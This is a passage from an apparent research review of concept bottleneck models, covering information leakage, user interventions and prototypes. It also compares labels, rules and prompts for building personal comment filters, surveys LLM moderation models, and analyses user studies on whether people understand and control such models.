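Rounding scores to 0 or 1 also remedies leakage. Both emails in the example would then score 1, and confirming that score would change nothing, but the model would lose its only means of telling them apart. Havasi and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy of yes-or-no scores partly to missing concepts and partly to detectors that work separately. Separate detectors can report both "fur" and "scales" on one animal, so the researchers give each detector the previous detectors' answers. They also add unnamed concepts that the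 model learns. With these changes, yes-or-no models became about as accurate as leaky ones and benefited much more from interventions.

Even yes-or-no scores can leak extra information if there are enough of them, since the answers to ten meaningless questions can still sort images into 1,024 groups. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by replacing the trained label predictor with a fixed table. A language model lists the concepts that belong to each category, and the program adds up their scores. Because the table is fixed, training cannot make it rely on irrelevant concepts. However, no concept can count against a category, so a user could not specify that being fried counts against a food being healthy.

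Independent training uses only the true concept values to train the label predictor, so the predictor can't learn to treat scores of 0.71 and 0.93 differently. As with rounding, how much accuracy this loses depends on how complete the concept list is.

Unnamed channels avoid most of this loss by giving the label predictor extra numbers computed from the input. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, compared jointly trained models using full and shortened lists of concepts. The table shows the share of labels predicted correctly.

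| Model | Birds, all 112 concepts | Birds, a quarter of them | Mammals, all 85 concepts | A tenth of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 71.0% | 56.5% | 87.5% | 76.3% |
| CBM with unnamed channels | 73.7% | 72.1% | 88.2% | 89.4% |
| Network without concepts | 71.2% | 71.4% | 89.2% | 89.3% |

When the model also had unnamed channels, shortening the concept list made little difference. But users can't interpret these channels, and adding them doesn't necessarily stop the named scores from carrying extra information. When Mahinpei and colleagues added an unnamed channel to their three-concept model, it did not reliably pick up the missing concept, and it sometimes carried information about the named ones. Havasi and colleagues' version at least lets the user switch the channel off and see what the model would predict from the named concepts alone.

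### Checking a concept against pictures

None of these remedies controls what a detector bases its score on. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* mapped the pixels that most influenced each score. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird and the one for "leg colour" missed the leg, even with independent training. The paper notes that such maps may be unreliable, but one would expect this result from a dataset that assigns attributes by species.

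Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, let users check a concept by looking at pictures. Their model cuts a photograph into parts, such as the hair, skin, lips and nose of a face, and compares each part with stored image parts called prototypes. The weight of prototype j is

exp(similarity to j) / sum of exp(similarity) over all prototypes.

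Each prototype has an entry for every concept, and a concept's score is the weighted average of the prototypes' entries for it. The model then rounds each score to yes or no.

Suppose that, for a photograph of oven-baked fish in breadcrumbs, the model assigns weights of 0.7 to a breaded fish prototype, 0.2 to a battered fish prototype and 0.1 to a lettuce prototype. If the table lists both fish prototypes as fried, the score for "fried" is 0.9. A user who sees that the breaded fish was baked in an oven can change that prototype's entry to "not fried", which lowers the score to 0.2. Because this edits the model, it also corrects the scores for later photographs of similar fish. The user can also add or delete prototypes. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled some of the training data, removing or correcting the wrong prototypes improved accuracy.

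The model was slightly less accurate than an ordinary CBM, with 63.4% of labels correct against 63.6% for birds, and 83.0% against 84.0% for faces. But its table could take a lot of work to read, because the model used 120 prototypes for faces and 350 for birds. With the usual 112 bird concepts, the bird table would have 39,200 entries. The bird prototypes also represent whole photographs, so people can't use them to check whether "leg colour" depends on the leg. The researchers did not test whether people notice wrong entries.

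A single prototype can also mix several concepts. In *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), users look at one prototype's image patches and decide whether they show one concept or two. If there are two, users sort the patches and then judge whether the resulting groups are more consistent than the original.

### The case for leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. A list of concepts is rarely complete, because concepts are expensive to label and hard to foresee. A model that predicts only from an incomplete list will be less accurate, and user studies suggest that people don't want to give up accuracy for interpretability. A practical CBM therefore needs some way to use information that isn't on the list.

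The first premise is hard to dispute, since even the practitioners who tried Model Sketching thought of more than half their ideas after they had started.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage "benign" if the unnamed part of the model retains what the list of concepts misses and the information about each named concept stays in the part that an intervention changes. To encourage this, the paper adds a term to the training loss, the label loss when every concept is set to its true value.

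The main test used 22 bird concepts. An independently trained CBM identified 47.6% of the birds, while a model with 500 unnamed channels and the new term identified 73.3%. The second model's concept scores were about as accurate (an AUC of 0.937, against 0.939 for the CBM), and it improved more with interventions. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as for two independently trained CBMs. Without the new term, only 2.0 were the same.

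This is good evidence that a leaky model can use its named concepts sensibly, but the five largest weights don't show how much the unnamed channels contribute in total. For example, 500 weights of 0.05 add up to 25, while five weights of 1 add up to only 5. The gain of almost 26 percentage points must come largely from information the user can't see.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the concept list is incomplete, even a CBM without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. That seems wrong, because the model's answer still follows entirely from the concept scores, though the list may be too short to determine the bird's true species. A user can therefore trace how the model went wrong.

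Whether leakage is acceptable depends on what the user wants to control. If a dietitian has labelled the photographs herself, unnamed channels may pick up criteria she applies but cannot name, which would bring the classifier closer to what she means. But if she wants the classifier to ignore something, such as the white plates from one restaurant, setting the weight of "white plate" to zero may not be enough, because an unnamed channel may still detect the plates.

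Another of Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments weakens the usual test of whether a model uses concepts properly. The researchers trained a network with the new term but without any loss for wrong concept scores. It still became more accurate when they set 22 of its internal values to the true concepts, even though those values had matched the concepts with an AUC of only 0.81 beforehand. Corrections can thus improve the labels even when the scores a user reads are a mediocre guide to the concepts.

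### Correct answers that make the label worse

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Espinosa Zarlenga also co-wrote, proves that correcting a concept can do arbitrarily large damage even if a model meets the two conditions almost perfectly. The label predictor may have learned to compensate for a detector's mistakes, and it keeps compensating after the user corrects them.

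Suppose a healthy-food model adds 3 for leafy vegetables and subtracts 2 for "fried". Its "fried" detector misses tempura, so an unnamed channel has learned to subtract 2 for tempura. A large salad with a little tempura scores 3 − 2 = 1 and is labelled "healthy", as the user intends. If she notices the tempura and marks the dish as fried, the score drops to 3 − 2 − 2 = −1 and the label changes to "unhealthy".

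Verghese and colleagues looked for such effects in bird models with 50 concepts and unnamed channels, correcting the concepts in 512 random orders. Without an added training term, the average loss was higher after all 50 corrections than before the first. Espinosa Zarlenga's term fixed this, but the loss still rose above its starting level at some point in 91.2% of the orders, which matters because users rarely correct every concept. A further term, which penalises any single correction that raises the loss, reduced that share to 51.4% with almost no effect on accuracy.

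Most of these rises were tiny. The largest rise in each model averaged 0.0054 with Espinosa Zarlenga's term alone and 0.0004 with both. But these figures are averages over all the test photographs, so the rise for a particular photograph could be much greater. The corrections also came from the dataset, not from people.

### Unfamiliar images

Leakage that improves accuracy on familiar images can reduce it when conditions change, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call "leakage poisoning". They added random black and white specks to test photographs and then corrected the concepts. With every concept corrected, an ordinary CBM was as accurate on noisy photographs as on clean ones, because its label predictor receives only the concepts. Models with unnamed channels or richer concept representations stayed much less accurate on the noisy photographs, because information from the damaged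 image still reached the label predictor.

This is a serious weakness for a user who relies on interventions, since she is most likely to step in when an image is poor but she can still read it. The researchers' alternative, MixCEM, represents each concept by a fixed part, which is the same for every image, and a part computed from the image at hand:

representation = fixed part + (1 − H) × image part,

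where H is the entropy of the detector's prediction. If the detector gives a probability of 0.5, H is 1 and the image part disappears. At 0.9, H is 0.47 and about half of it remains. The method assumes that detectors become uncertain on unfamiliar images. They did on the noisy photographs, but a detector that is confidently wrong would let the misleading information through.

With interventions, MixCEM was much more accurate on noisy images than the other models that allow leakage. But when there were no interventions, noise in 5% of the pixels still cut its accuracy from 74.5% to 29.7% on the bird images with a quarter of the concepts. A leading earlier design fell from 74.4% to 24.1%.

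### When the named concepts don't fit together

A missing concept can also make the named concepts appear to contradict each other. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, illustrate this with a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and describes every position by its distances from the North and South Poles. On the Earth's surface, getting closer to one pole means getting farther from the other. If the traveller dives into the ocean, both distances shrink, which the traveller can't explain without the concept of depth.

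To find such cases, the researchers compare the named concepts with unnamed patterns that an algorithm extracts from a pretrained model's embeddings. They measure the similarity between each pair on a scale from −1 to 1, giving more weight to differences that affect the label. Two named concepts are "frustrated" by a pattern if the sign of their similarity to each other differs from the sign of

(similarity of the first to the pattern) × (similarity of the second to the pattern).

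If the two distances have a similarity of −0.4 to each other, and −0.6 and −0.5 to depth, the product of their similarities to depth is +0.30. This product and the −0.4 have opposite signs, and the size of the product measures the frustration.

In 50 simulations of a round world and 50 of a flat one, the measure was significantly higher for the round world. An ordinary similarity measure, which does not use the label, did not distinguish them. The researchers also report finding frustration in real language and image tasks, where adding the missing concept changed how the other concepts were related to one another in the model.

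A high value would give someone defining a classifier a reason to look for another concept. But the algorithm supplies only a pattern, so she would still have to look at examples of it, work out what they have in common and decide whether that belongs in her definition.

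## Labelling, rules and prompts compared

Someone who runs a video channel can now write "remove comments that insult people" and have a language model apply it to every comment. If one sentence is enough, there is little reason to label hundreds of examples or list component concepts. Researchers have tested how well people without technical training can specify a classifier with a prompt, and how prompting compares with the older methods.

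### Fifteen minutes with each method

*End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) compared labelling, rules and prompts. The 37 participants had no programming experience, and most were undergraduates. Each participant imagined running a YouTube channel whose videos on gun control had gone viral, and used all three methods to build filters for unwanted comments. The researchers selected comments from three real videos so that about half the comments were toxic according to Perspective API, an automatic toxicity detector.

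Participants first marked 100 comments as "keep" or "remove", choosing "remove" for 35 on average. These labels were the standard for judging all three of their filters. Participants then had 15 minutes to build a filter with each method, in random order, not counting time spent waiting for the computer.

To build a filter from labels, participants marked more comments. The program chose these comments by active learning and used them to train a simple classifier on embeddings. To write a rule, participants listed phrases. A rule could require a phrase from one list or from each of two lists, and it could have exceptions. The program suggested similar phrases and caught spelling variants such as "coooool". To write a prompt, participants described a kind of comment to remove, with optional examples, and a 2023 version of GPT-4 judged each comment. With rules and prompts, participants could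 see which comments their filter removed and which rule or prompt had removed them.

The table shows the differences between the methods' average scores. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Measure | Prompts minus labels, 5 min | 15 min | Prompts minus rules, 5 min | 15 min | Rules minus labels, 5 min | 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.02 | 0.00 | +0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
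| Precision | +0.13* | +0.07 | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.10 | +0.10* |
| Recall | +0.19* | +0.21* | +0.28* | +0.23* | −0.09 | −0.03 |
| F1 | +0.16* | +0.14* | +0.16* | +0.11* | +0.01 | +0.04 |

Prompts had the best F1 score because they caught more of the unwanted comments, but their accuracy was no better. Their recall was 0.23 higher than that of rules, so with 35 unwanted comments in 100, they correctly removed about eight more. Since accuracy was the same, prompts must also have removed about eight more comments that the participant wanted to keep. Some participants would accept these extra removals, including one who said there was plenty of other content to see. Another worried about an echo chamber and preferred a filter that removed too little.

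Prompts also worked quickly, reaching 95% of their best F1 score within five minutes on average. After that they improved little, while rules kept catching more comments, and the gap in F1 between the two shrank by about a third. Precision did not improve for either during the last ten minutes. Participants tended to add new rules or prompts instead of narrowing the old ones. The filter removed a comment if any rule or prompt matched it, so each addition could only lead to more removals.

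The study compares whole systems, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from the form of input. The labelling system trained a small classifier from scratch on far fewer labels than the 600 that Stretcu and colleagues' volunteers gave. GPT-4 had learned a great deal about insults before anyone wrote a prompt.

### When each method was easiest

Participants who could recognise unwanted comments but could not explain what made them unwanted found labelling easiest. One trusted the algorithm to find a pattern more than they trusted themselves. Participants rated labelling as significantly less demanding and frustrating than the other two methods. But labelling annoyed people who already knew what they wanted. One wanted to remove calls for violence but could not find any comments to label as examples. Another worried that if all the comments they removed mentioned Texas, the algorithm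 would learn to remove comments about Texas.

Rules suited specific topics. One participant would use them to avoid news of a bombing, which a short list of words could catch. They worked less well when the meaning depended on how the words were related. Someone who wanted to remove personal attacks on an organisation made one list of insults and one of organisations, but a comment can contain a word from each list without insulting the organisation.

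Prompts were easiest for clear, general preferences, such as removing hate speech. GPT-4 could recognise many other such words from a few examples.

Improving a prompt was harder. Participants struggled to explain the difference between a mild insult and a harmful one. GPT-4 sometimes kept comments that a participant had pasted into the prompt as examples of what to remove, and one filter removed "Jessica is the best". Newer models probably make fewer of these errors, but each person still has to convey where they draw the line between mild and harmful. Some participants responded by writing prompts that just listed banned words, which amounts to writing rules. Many added examples, which serve as labels, and four included more than five.

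Rules gave participants a stronger sense of transparency and control. One participant preferred rules because "with the prompts, you don't know what's going on", even though prompts caught more. Seeing the cause of an error did not always help participants fix it, because a phrase list can't account for context.

When participants ranked the methods for use in real life, no method ranked significantly higher than the others. Besides ease of use, the number of comments people must read matters if they want a filter because the comments upset them. Participants had to read about 130 comments to build a filter with labels or rules, but only 53 with prompts.

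### Letting the user direct the improvements

A language model can help with the part that participants found hardest, which was improving a prompt. Whereas *Agile Deliberation* rewrites the user's definition automatically, Wang, Yurechko and Zhang (2025), in *Promptimizer*, have the user decide what to fix and which change to accept. Each filter consists of an overall description, a list of things to catch, a list of things not to catch and four examples. The process has five steps:

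1. The user writes a short description or pastes in a comment she wants to catch. A language model expands this into a fuller draft, which she can edit.
2. The system classifies each comment five times, alongside other comments in a different order each time, and takes the majority verdict. It then asks her to label 20 comments, starting with those on which the five verdicts disagreed.
3. The system uses her labels to improve the draft, and she starts using the filter.
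4. As she reads her comments, she marks the filter's mistakes. She can pick one mistake and choose or edit a written explanation of what went wrong, or pick a cause that several mistakes seem to share.
5. The language model proposes changes, each of which adds or rewrites a single item on one of the two lists. The system tests them on her labelled comments and shows how many mistakes each would fix and how many it would introduce. She chooses one.

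Suppose a user wants to find informed comments about technology products, and the filter misses one about electric cars because the model doesn't classify cars as technology. She selects that mistake, confirms the explanation and accepts a new item that includes electric cars. She can also edit the description directly or label more comments.

Sixteen students tried the method on YouTube comments about politics or food. The researchers compared it with ProTeGi, a program that rewrites prompts to fit the user's first labels. Both methods started from the same filter and had three rounds to improve it.

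| Filter | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.711 | 0.507 | 0.570 |
| After three rounds directed by the user | 0.717 | 0.599 | 0.638 |
| After three automatic rounds | 0.732 | 0.598 | 0.630 |

(The paper prints the F1 column under "accuracy" and gives a higher set of figures as F1. The headings are probably swapped, because an average F1 score can't be higher than the midpoint between average precision and average recall. That midpoint is 0.658 for the user-directed filters, and the printed F1 is 0.756.)

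The users' involvement made no measurable difference to the final scores. All 16 still preferred directing the changes themselves, although they found it fairly demanding. They rated the resulting filters as better and the changes as easier to understand. They may have fixed the mistakes that mattered most to them, which a test on 100 comments might not detect. They may also have overrated filters they had worked on. The method helped users who were still revising their definition. One participant realised that some early labels were wrong and corrected them, whereas the automatic program kept fitting the prompt to the original labels.

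The researchers then built the method into a tool called Puffin, which ten YouTube creators used for three weeks. They made 41 filters, 23 for unwanted comments and 18 for comments they wanted to find, such as ideas for new videos. The study required each creator to make at least one new filter a week, which accounts for roughly three quarters of the total. One creator, whose channel covers natural disasters, wanted to catch conspiracy theories and comments pushing a political agenda. When he had to label the 20 comments, he found he was less sure what he meant by these than he had thought.

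The creators were mostly satisfied with their filters, but the researchers did not measure the filters' accuracy in this study. The filters failed when a decision required information outside the comment. They could not tell whether a comment was relevant to the video, or whether an insult was aimed at the creator or another commenter. Six of the ten creators were interested in continuing to use Puffin. Running the language model cost $20 to $30 per person per week.

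### Models that apply a written policy

Platform-wide moderation systems have moved in the same direction. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) describes the retirement of Perspective API as part of a wider shift to language models, many of which apply a policy written in ordinary language. No policy can cover every edge case, so the model has to decide the rest.

*Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) presents a small NVIDIA model of this type. The operator supplies a policy in free text or a list of categories, and the model labels text and images as safe or unsafe. On two sets of custom policies, its F1 score averaged 0.85, against 0.83 for the best competing model. Its scores ranged from 0.72 for a policy about games to 1.00 for one about language learning. The model can also write out its reasoning first, which raised the score for the games policy to 0.83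 but lowered the score for a film policy from 0.86 to 0.73.

These scores are much higher than those of the Promptimizer filters, but the task is different. The scores measure how well the model applies a finished policy, according to the labels in the test sets, not whether the policy expresses what its author meant.

Models trained on a fixed list of harms can miss almost all violations of custom rules. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested two such models on conversations that broke user-written rules, and each detected only about 2% of the violations. DynaGuard-8B, which was trained to follow custom rules, detected 69%.

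Special training does not always help, however. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested a range of models on posts from the social network Bluesky. Shieldstral, a safety model built to accept different policies, had an F1 score of 0.13 on random posts, while the general-purpose model it was based on scored 0.35. Shieldstral flagged about a third of the posts, although only 2.7% broke the rules.

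The Bluesky study also gives a fairer comparison of written instructions and examples, because it tested the same models with each. On the random posts, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 score of 0.60 with the full policy and 0.59 with ten typical past decisions for each category. Only about 27 of the 1,000 random posts broke the rules, so this difference is too small to be meaningful. The examples were also at a disadvantage because they came from Bluesky's moderation service, and the researchers disagreed with about 16% of its decisions to flag a post. But running Gemini with the examples cost 2.7 times as much as running it with the policy.

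When the policy contained only the categories with short descriptions, models flagged far too many posts. Adding specific rules about what each category covers and excludes roughly halved the number of flagged posts and raised F1 scores by up to 25%. Someone who writes only "remove insults" is therefore likely to get a filter that removes too much, as many of Wang and colleagues' participants did.

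Examples may work better if the system looks up the most relevant ones. *Case as Judge* (2026) presents a method that finds past decisions similar to each new comment and classifies the comment by a vote among them. In three Reddit communities, the method had a precision of 87 to 90% and a recall of 90 to 92%, outperforming a model given a few examples in a prompt. The test did not compare it with a detailed written policy. Majumdar and colleagues also chose the past posts most similar to each new one, but this made their models flag too many posts, so the benefit probably depends on how the system uses the examples.

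OpenAI released its own model for custom policies, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes a test in which the model has to classify a text correctly under several policies at once. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger version scored 46.3%, against 43.2% for GPT-5. These scores are low partly because the test is so strict. A model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven policies would get all seven right only 48% of the time if its errors were independent. According to TechInformed, OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on large labelled sets can still do better on some complex risks.

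### Writing categories is easier than checking them

*Automatic, Real-time Classification of User Feedback Using Large Language Models* (Maddock, Leitner and Wu, 2026) describes a system that let Google staff sort survey comments about Google's products into categories they defined in plain English. The first version instead trained one classifier per category, and few teams adopted it. Labelling enough comments to train a classifier took at least as long as sorting the comments by hand, and someone with technical knowledge still had to build the classifier.

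In the second version, a researcher writes a name and a description for each category, and Gemini sorts the comments. The description for "poor performance", for example, mentions slowness, bugs and features that don't work. People without machine-learning training could write and revise these descriptions, but an engineer still had to connect the system to the data.

Judging the results was harder. Maddock and colleagues found that doing more than reading a few classified comments took some knowledge of machine learning. The only reliable method they knew was to compare the model's decisions with comments that a person had already sorted. The team in their case study already had some from its earlier manual work. A team without them would have to label a test set, which would use up some of the time saved by writing a description.

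### Four ways to catch the same comments

Suppose a woman runs a baking channel and wants to remove comments that insult her, but keep criticism of her recipes. She could use any of four methods:

| | Prompt | Rule | Labelled set | CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What she must put into words | What counts as an insult to her, with exceptions | The phrases that insults contain | Nothing, if she recognises an insult when she reads one | Component concepts, such as "insulting" and "aimed at the creator" |
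| What she can inspect | The text, but not how the model interprets it | Everything, including the phrase that matched | Her labels, but not what the model learned from them | The concept scores and weights, but not how a detector reaches a score |
| What one edit changes | Possibly any comment | Only comments that contain the phrase | Possibly any comment, usually by a little | One comment if she corrects a score, or all comments with that concept if she changes a weight |
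| How she finds the cause of an error | She tries different wordings | She looks at the phrase that matched | She can seldom trace it to particular labels | She checks whether a score or a weight is wrong |

A viewer writes "I'm such an idiot, I forgot the yeast", and the filter removes it. If the filter uses a rule, the channel's owner sees at once that "idiot" was the cause. She could add "I'm" as an exception, but that would also let through "I'm amazed anyone watches this idiot". She can search her comments for "I'm" to see exactly what the exception would change.

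With a prompt, she can add a sentence about people who insult themselves, which would probably fix the error and cover phrases she hasn't thought of. She has to run the new prompt on other comments to find out whether it changed anything else. With a labelled set, she marks the comment as "keep" and retrains the classifier, but one more label may not change the verdict even on this comment.

A CBM could add the scores for "insulting" and "aimed at the creator" and remove a comment if the sum is above 1.5. If this comment scores 0.9 and 0.8, the sum is 1.7. She can see that the second score is wrong and set it to zero, which lowers the sum to 0.9 and keeps the comment. If the detector often makes this mistake, she has to improve it with more labels or a better question. If the scores leak, even a correct change could have the wrong effect.

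The CBM column describes how such a model works, because neither of Wang and colleagues' studies included a system called a CBM. But the prompt system in the first study was in effect a CBM whose concepts were the user's own categories, since it queried GPT-4 about each category separately. In pilot tests, the researchers had combined all the categories into one question, and the model skipped some comments or categories. Newer models handle long instructions better, but separate questions still show the user which category led to a removal.

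No method shows her the errors she hasn't come across. She may notice insults that the filter misses, because they stay on the page, but she won't see the friendly comments it removes unless she has it hold them for review. She could label a random sample to estimate both kinds of error, but if insults were as rare as rule-breaking posts on Bluesky, a sample of 100 comments would include only about three insults.

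## Whether people understand and control concept bottleneck models

The owner of the baking channel could correct a CBM's mistake by setting one score to zero, but only if she looked at the scores, noticed the wrong one and understood what changing it would do. Most research on CBMs assumes that users will do all this. The few studies that tested it with people measured different things, from whether people recognise a concept to whether they make better decisions.

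### What a study can measure

The easiest test is whether people can tell what a concept stands for. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), 72 people picked the odd one out of five images, chose an image that belonged with four others, and named a group of images in one or two words. Someone can do well on these tasks without knowing how the model uses the concept.

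Predicting the model's output is harder. *ConSim* (2025) describes the usual procedure. Participants read about the task and may also learn which concepts matter most to the model. They then study examples with the model's predictions, and predict its output for new examples. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) calls this forward simulation. In counterfactual simulation, participants see an input and the model's output, and predict the output after a change to the input. For example, they might predict whether the phishing detector would still classify an email as fraudulent if its deadline were removed. Anyone who wants to edit a model needs this kind of knowledge.

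People can often predict an accurate model's outputs just by knowing the right answers. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) used texts that the models classified with 80 to 90% accuracy, so a participant who classified every text correctly would have predicted 80 to 90% of the outputs without understanding the models. Participants first classified the texts without an explanation, which provides a baseline.

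People's opinions of an explanation cannot replace such tests. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, which collected more than 2,100 responses, users rated one combined form of explanation among the best, but it did not clearly help them predict the model's outputs.

Other studies measure what people do with a model's advice. If there are only two possible answers, a person's accuracy is

m × (share of correct labels she accepts) + (1 − m) × (share of wrong labels she rejects),

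where m is the model's accuracy. Trusting a model to the right degree means keeping both shares high. How often she agrees with it is a poor guide to this. Suppose a model is right about eight emails out of ten, and two users each agree with it on eight. The first accepts the eight correct labels and rejects the two wrong ones, and gets everything right. The second accepts both wrong labels and only six of the correct ones, and gets six right. Both agree with the model exactly as often as it is right.

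Control is separate from understanding. A user controls a model if it changes in the way she wanted and otherwise stays the same. The practitioners who removed misleading concepts from post-hoc CBMs had some control in this sense, since the models became more accurate on the affected categories.

### Clinicians and card players

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) ran two studies in which people worked on a task with a concept bottleneck model, reported in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. The researchers measured people's accuracy and how often they agreed with the model, treating agreement as a sign of trust.

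In the first study, 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology looked at ten skin images and decided whether each showed a melanoma or a seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. A CBM with 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", provided a second opinion, which was right for seven of the ten images. The clinicians could move a slider for each concept and see whether the CBM's diagnosis changed. One of two groups of clinicians also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a score.

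The clinicians got 78.3% of the diagnoses right. The seven who used the sliders scored 78.6% and the five who did not scored 78.0%. Bogani and colleagues point out that the study can't show whether the model helped, because it had no unaided group.

Clinicians agreed with the model 81.8% of the time when they didn't move a slider, and with its original diagnosis 65.6% of the time when they did. Because the model was right 70% of the time, Furby and colleagues conclude that clinicians trusted it too much when they did not intervene, and that intervening brought their trust closer to the right level. But these percentages match 72 of 88 decisions and 21 of 32, so the comparison seems to be between decisions rather than between people. Clinicians may have moved the sliders when they already doubted the diagnosis, which alone would lower agreement.

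The second study had 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, who each played 15 games of Blackjack. A CBM suggested moves in all but the first game. Its concepts were details of the cards, such as the player's total and the dealer's first card. A move counted as correct if it matched a published strategy guide, so luck did not affect the score.

One model suggested the correct move for 98.9% of its test images. The researchers trained the other on cards with a different design for aces and sevens, which lowered its accuracy to 81.3%. (The figures of 99.8% and 96.4% later in the paper are the accuracies of the concept scores.) With each model, 13 people saw only the suggested move, 13 also saw the concepts, 13 could also change the concepts, and 13 had all of this plus saliency maps. The table shows the share of correct moves. In the last two rows, the first figure is for people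 who never used the sliders and the second is for those who did.

| What participants received | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Move, concepts and sliders | 86.6% / 83.8% | 75.7% / 84.3% |
| All of these and saliency maps | 83.4% / 83.4% | 83.5% / 86.6% |

Seeing the concepts improved accuracy compared with seeing only the move (p = 0.042). That p-value comes from a one-tailed test, which can detect a difference only in the expected direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.084, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Participants who intervened did not do significantly better than those without sliders (p = 0.27) or those who had sliders but didn't use them (p = 0.195).

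Players also agreed with the model more often when they changed a concept, on 86.7% of those moves compared with 77.1% of the others. Because accuracy improved only with the inaccurate model, Furby and colleagues warn that interventions can lead people to trust a model too much. The evidence for this is weak, since the intervention counts imply that players changed concepts on only about 60 moves. The 86.7% also counts moves that matched the model's suggestion either before or after the change, which made agreement more likely. Counting only the last suggestion, agreement was 83.3%.

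With the accurate model, too little trust seems to have been the bigger problem. If that model did as well in the games as on its test images, a player who always followed it would have made the correct move 98.9% of the time. The players agreed with it only about 80% of the time, and no group did better than 91.0%.

The players' ratings of the explanations barely differed between groups. On a questionnaire about how well the explanations showed the reasons for a suggestion, people who saw only the accurate model's moves gave an average score of 0.74 out of 1, as did some groups with concepts and sliders.

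### Emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues' two studies were much larger and included unaided groups. After exclusions, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and 342 classified photographs of sparrows as one of two species. All were native English speakers from the UK, recruited through Prolific. In every group, more than half used AI systems occasionally without a clear idea of how they work. Roughly a third had studied how these systems work, so not all participants were strictly non-experts.

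Each person classified ten items and received no feedback. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right about eight and wrong about two. One group worked alone, and a second saw the model's label. A third also saw which of six concepts the model had detected, and a fourth could click the concepts to change them.

| Support | Emails: correct | Sparrows: correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
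| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and changeable concepts | 83% | 83% |

For emails, people did better with any of the three kinds of support than alone, with no significant differences between the three. For sparrows, both groups with concepts did significantly better than the unaided group, but the label-only group did not. However, the label-only group (79%) did not differ significantly from the group that could change concepts (83%; p = 0.637), so these results don't show that concepts help more than labels. Someone who accepted every label would have scored 80%.

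Participants who saw fixed concepts alongside the model's label did better than those who saw only the label when the model mislabelled emails, but not when it mislabelled sparrows. Participants who saw only the label classified 55% of the mislabelled emails correctly, compared with 68% for those who also saw fixed concepts, who did about as well as unaided participants. For the mislabelled sparrows, accuracy calculated from the published averages was roughly 70% for unaided participants, about 55% for those who saw only the label, and about 50% for those who also saw fixed concepts. Participants who could change the concepts got 60% right. None of the differences between groups was statistically significant for the sparrows. Participants may have found it easier to doubt a wrong label on an email because most people have some idea of what phishing looks like, while few can tell one kind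 of sparrow from another.

Part of the benefit with sparrows may have come from a list of the six features used as concepts, rather than from the model. Everyone studied three example photographs of each species, but only the groups with concepts read the list, which had pictures of where to look and noted which species each feature suggests. For instance, dark stripes on the chest suggest a Savannah sparrow. A fifth group with the list but no model would have shown how much the list helped.

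The sparrow study also excluded 209 of its 551 participants, mostly for failing attention checks. Two thirds of those who failed the checks were in the unaided group. The people who remained in that group may have been unusually careful, in which case the study underestimates how much the model helped.

### Who changed the concepts

Participants changed 22% of the email concepts that the model had got wrong and 9% of those it had got right. For sparrows, the figures were 33% and 5%. So they targeted their corrections fairly well but left most of the errors in place, even though the instructions asked them to adjust the concepts to match their own view.

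About a third of the people who could change concepts never did (31 of 87 with the emails and 30 of 86 with the sparrows). The others corrected roughly a third of the email errors and half of the sparrow errors. Among Furby and colleagues' participants, five of the 12 clinicians and 29 of the 52 Blackjack players with sliders never used them.

The email figures are less certain because people disagree about the concepts. When two of the researchers independently judged which concepts were present, they agreed on 74% of the email concepts and 90% of the bird features. Someone whose change to an email's tone, from operational to something else, was counted as wrong may have had a good reason for it.

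On the emails, accuracy was about the same whether participants changed a concept (82%) or not (83%). On the sparrows, participants were right 88% of the time when they changed a concept and 79% when they didn't. Without the 30 people who never clicked, the group's accuracy was 86%, significantly higher than the label-only group's 79% (p = 0.049).

This last comparison has a self-selection problem. It removes the least active people from one group and nobody from the other, so the remaining participants may simply have been keener. Bogani and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole result, because removing the least active people from the email study did not produce a comparable improvement, though it did produce some. After the removals, the odds of a correct answer rose from 1.65 to 2.04 times those of unaided participants for emails, and from 1.98 to 2.69 times for sparrows.

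A better argument is that people who clicked at least once were still more accurate on the photographs where they clicked than on those where they didn't. Differences in keenness between people do not easily explain this. However, they may have clicked on the photographs where they could see most clearly what was wrong, and they would have done well on those even without clicking.

### What happened to trust

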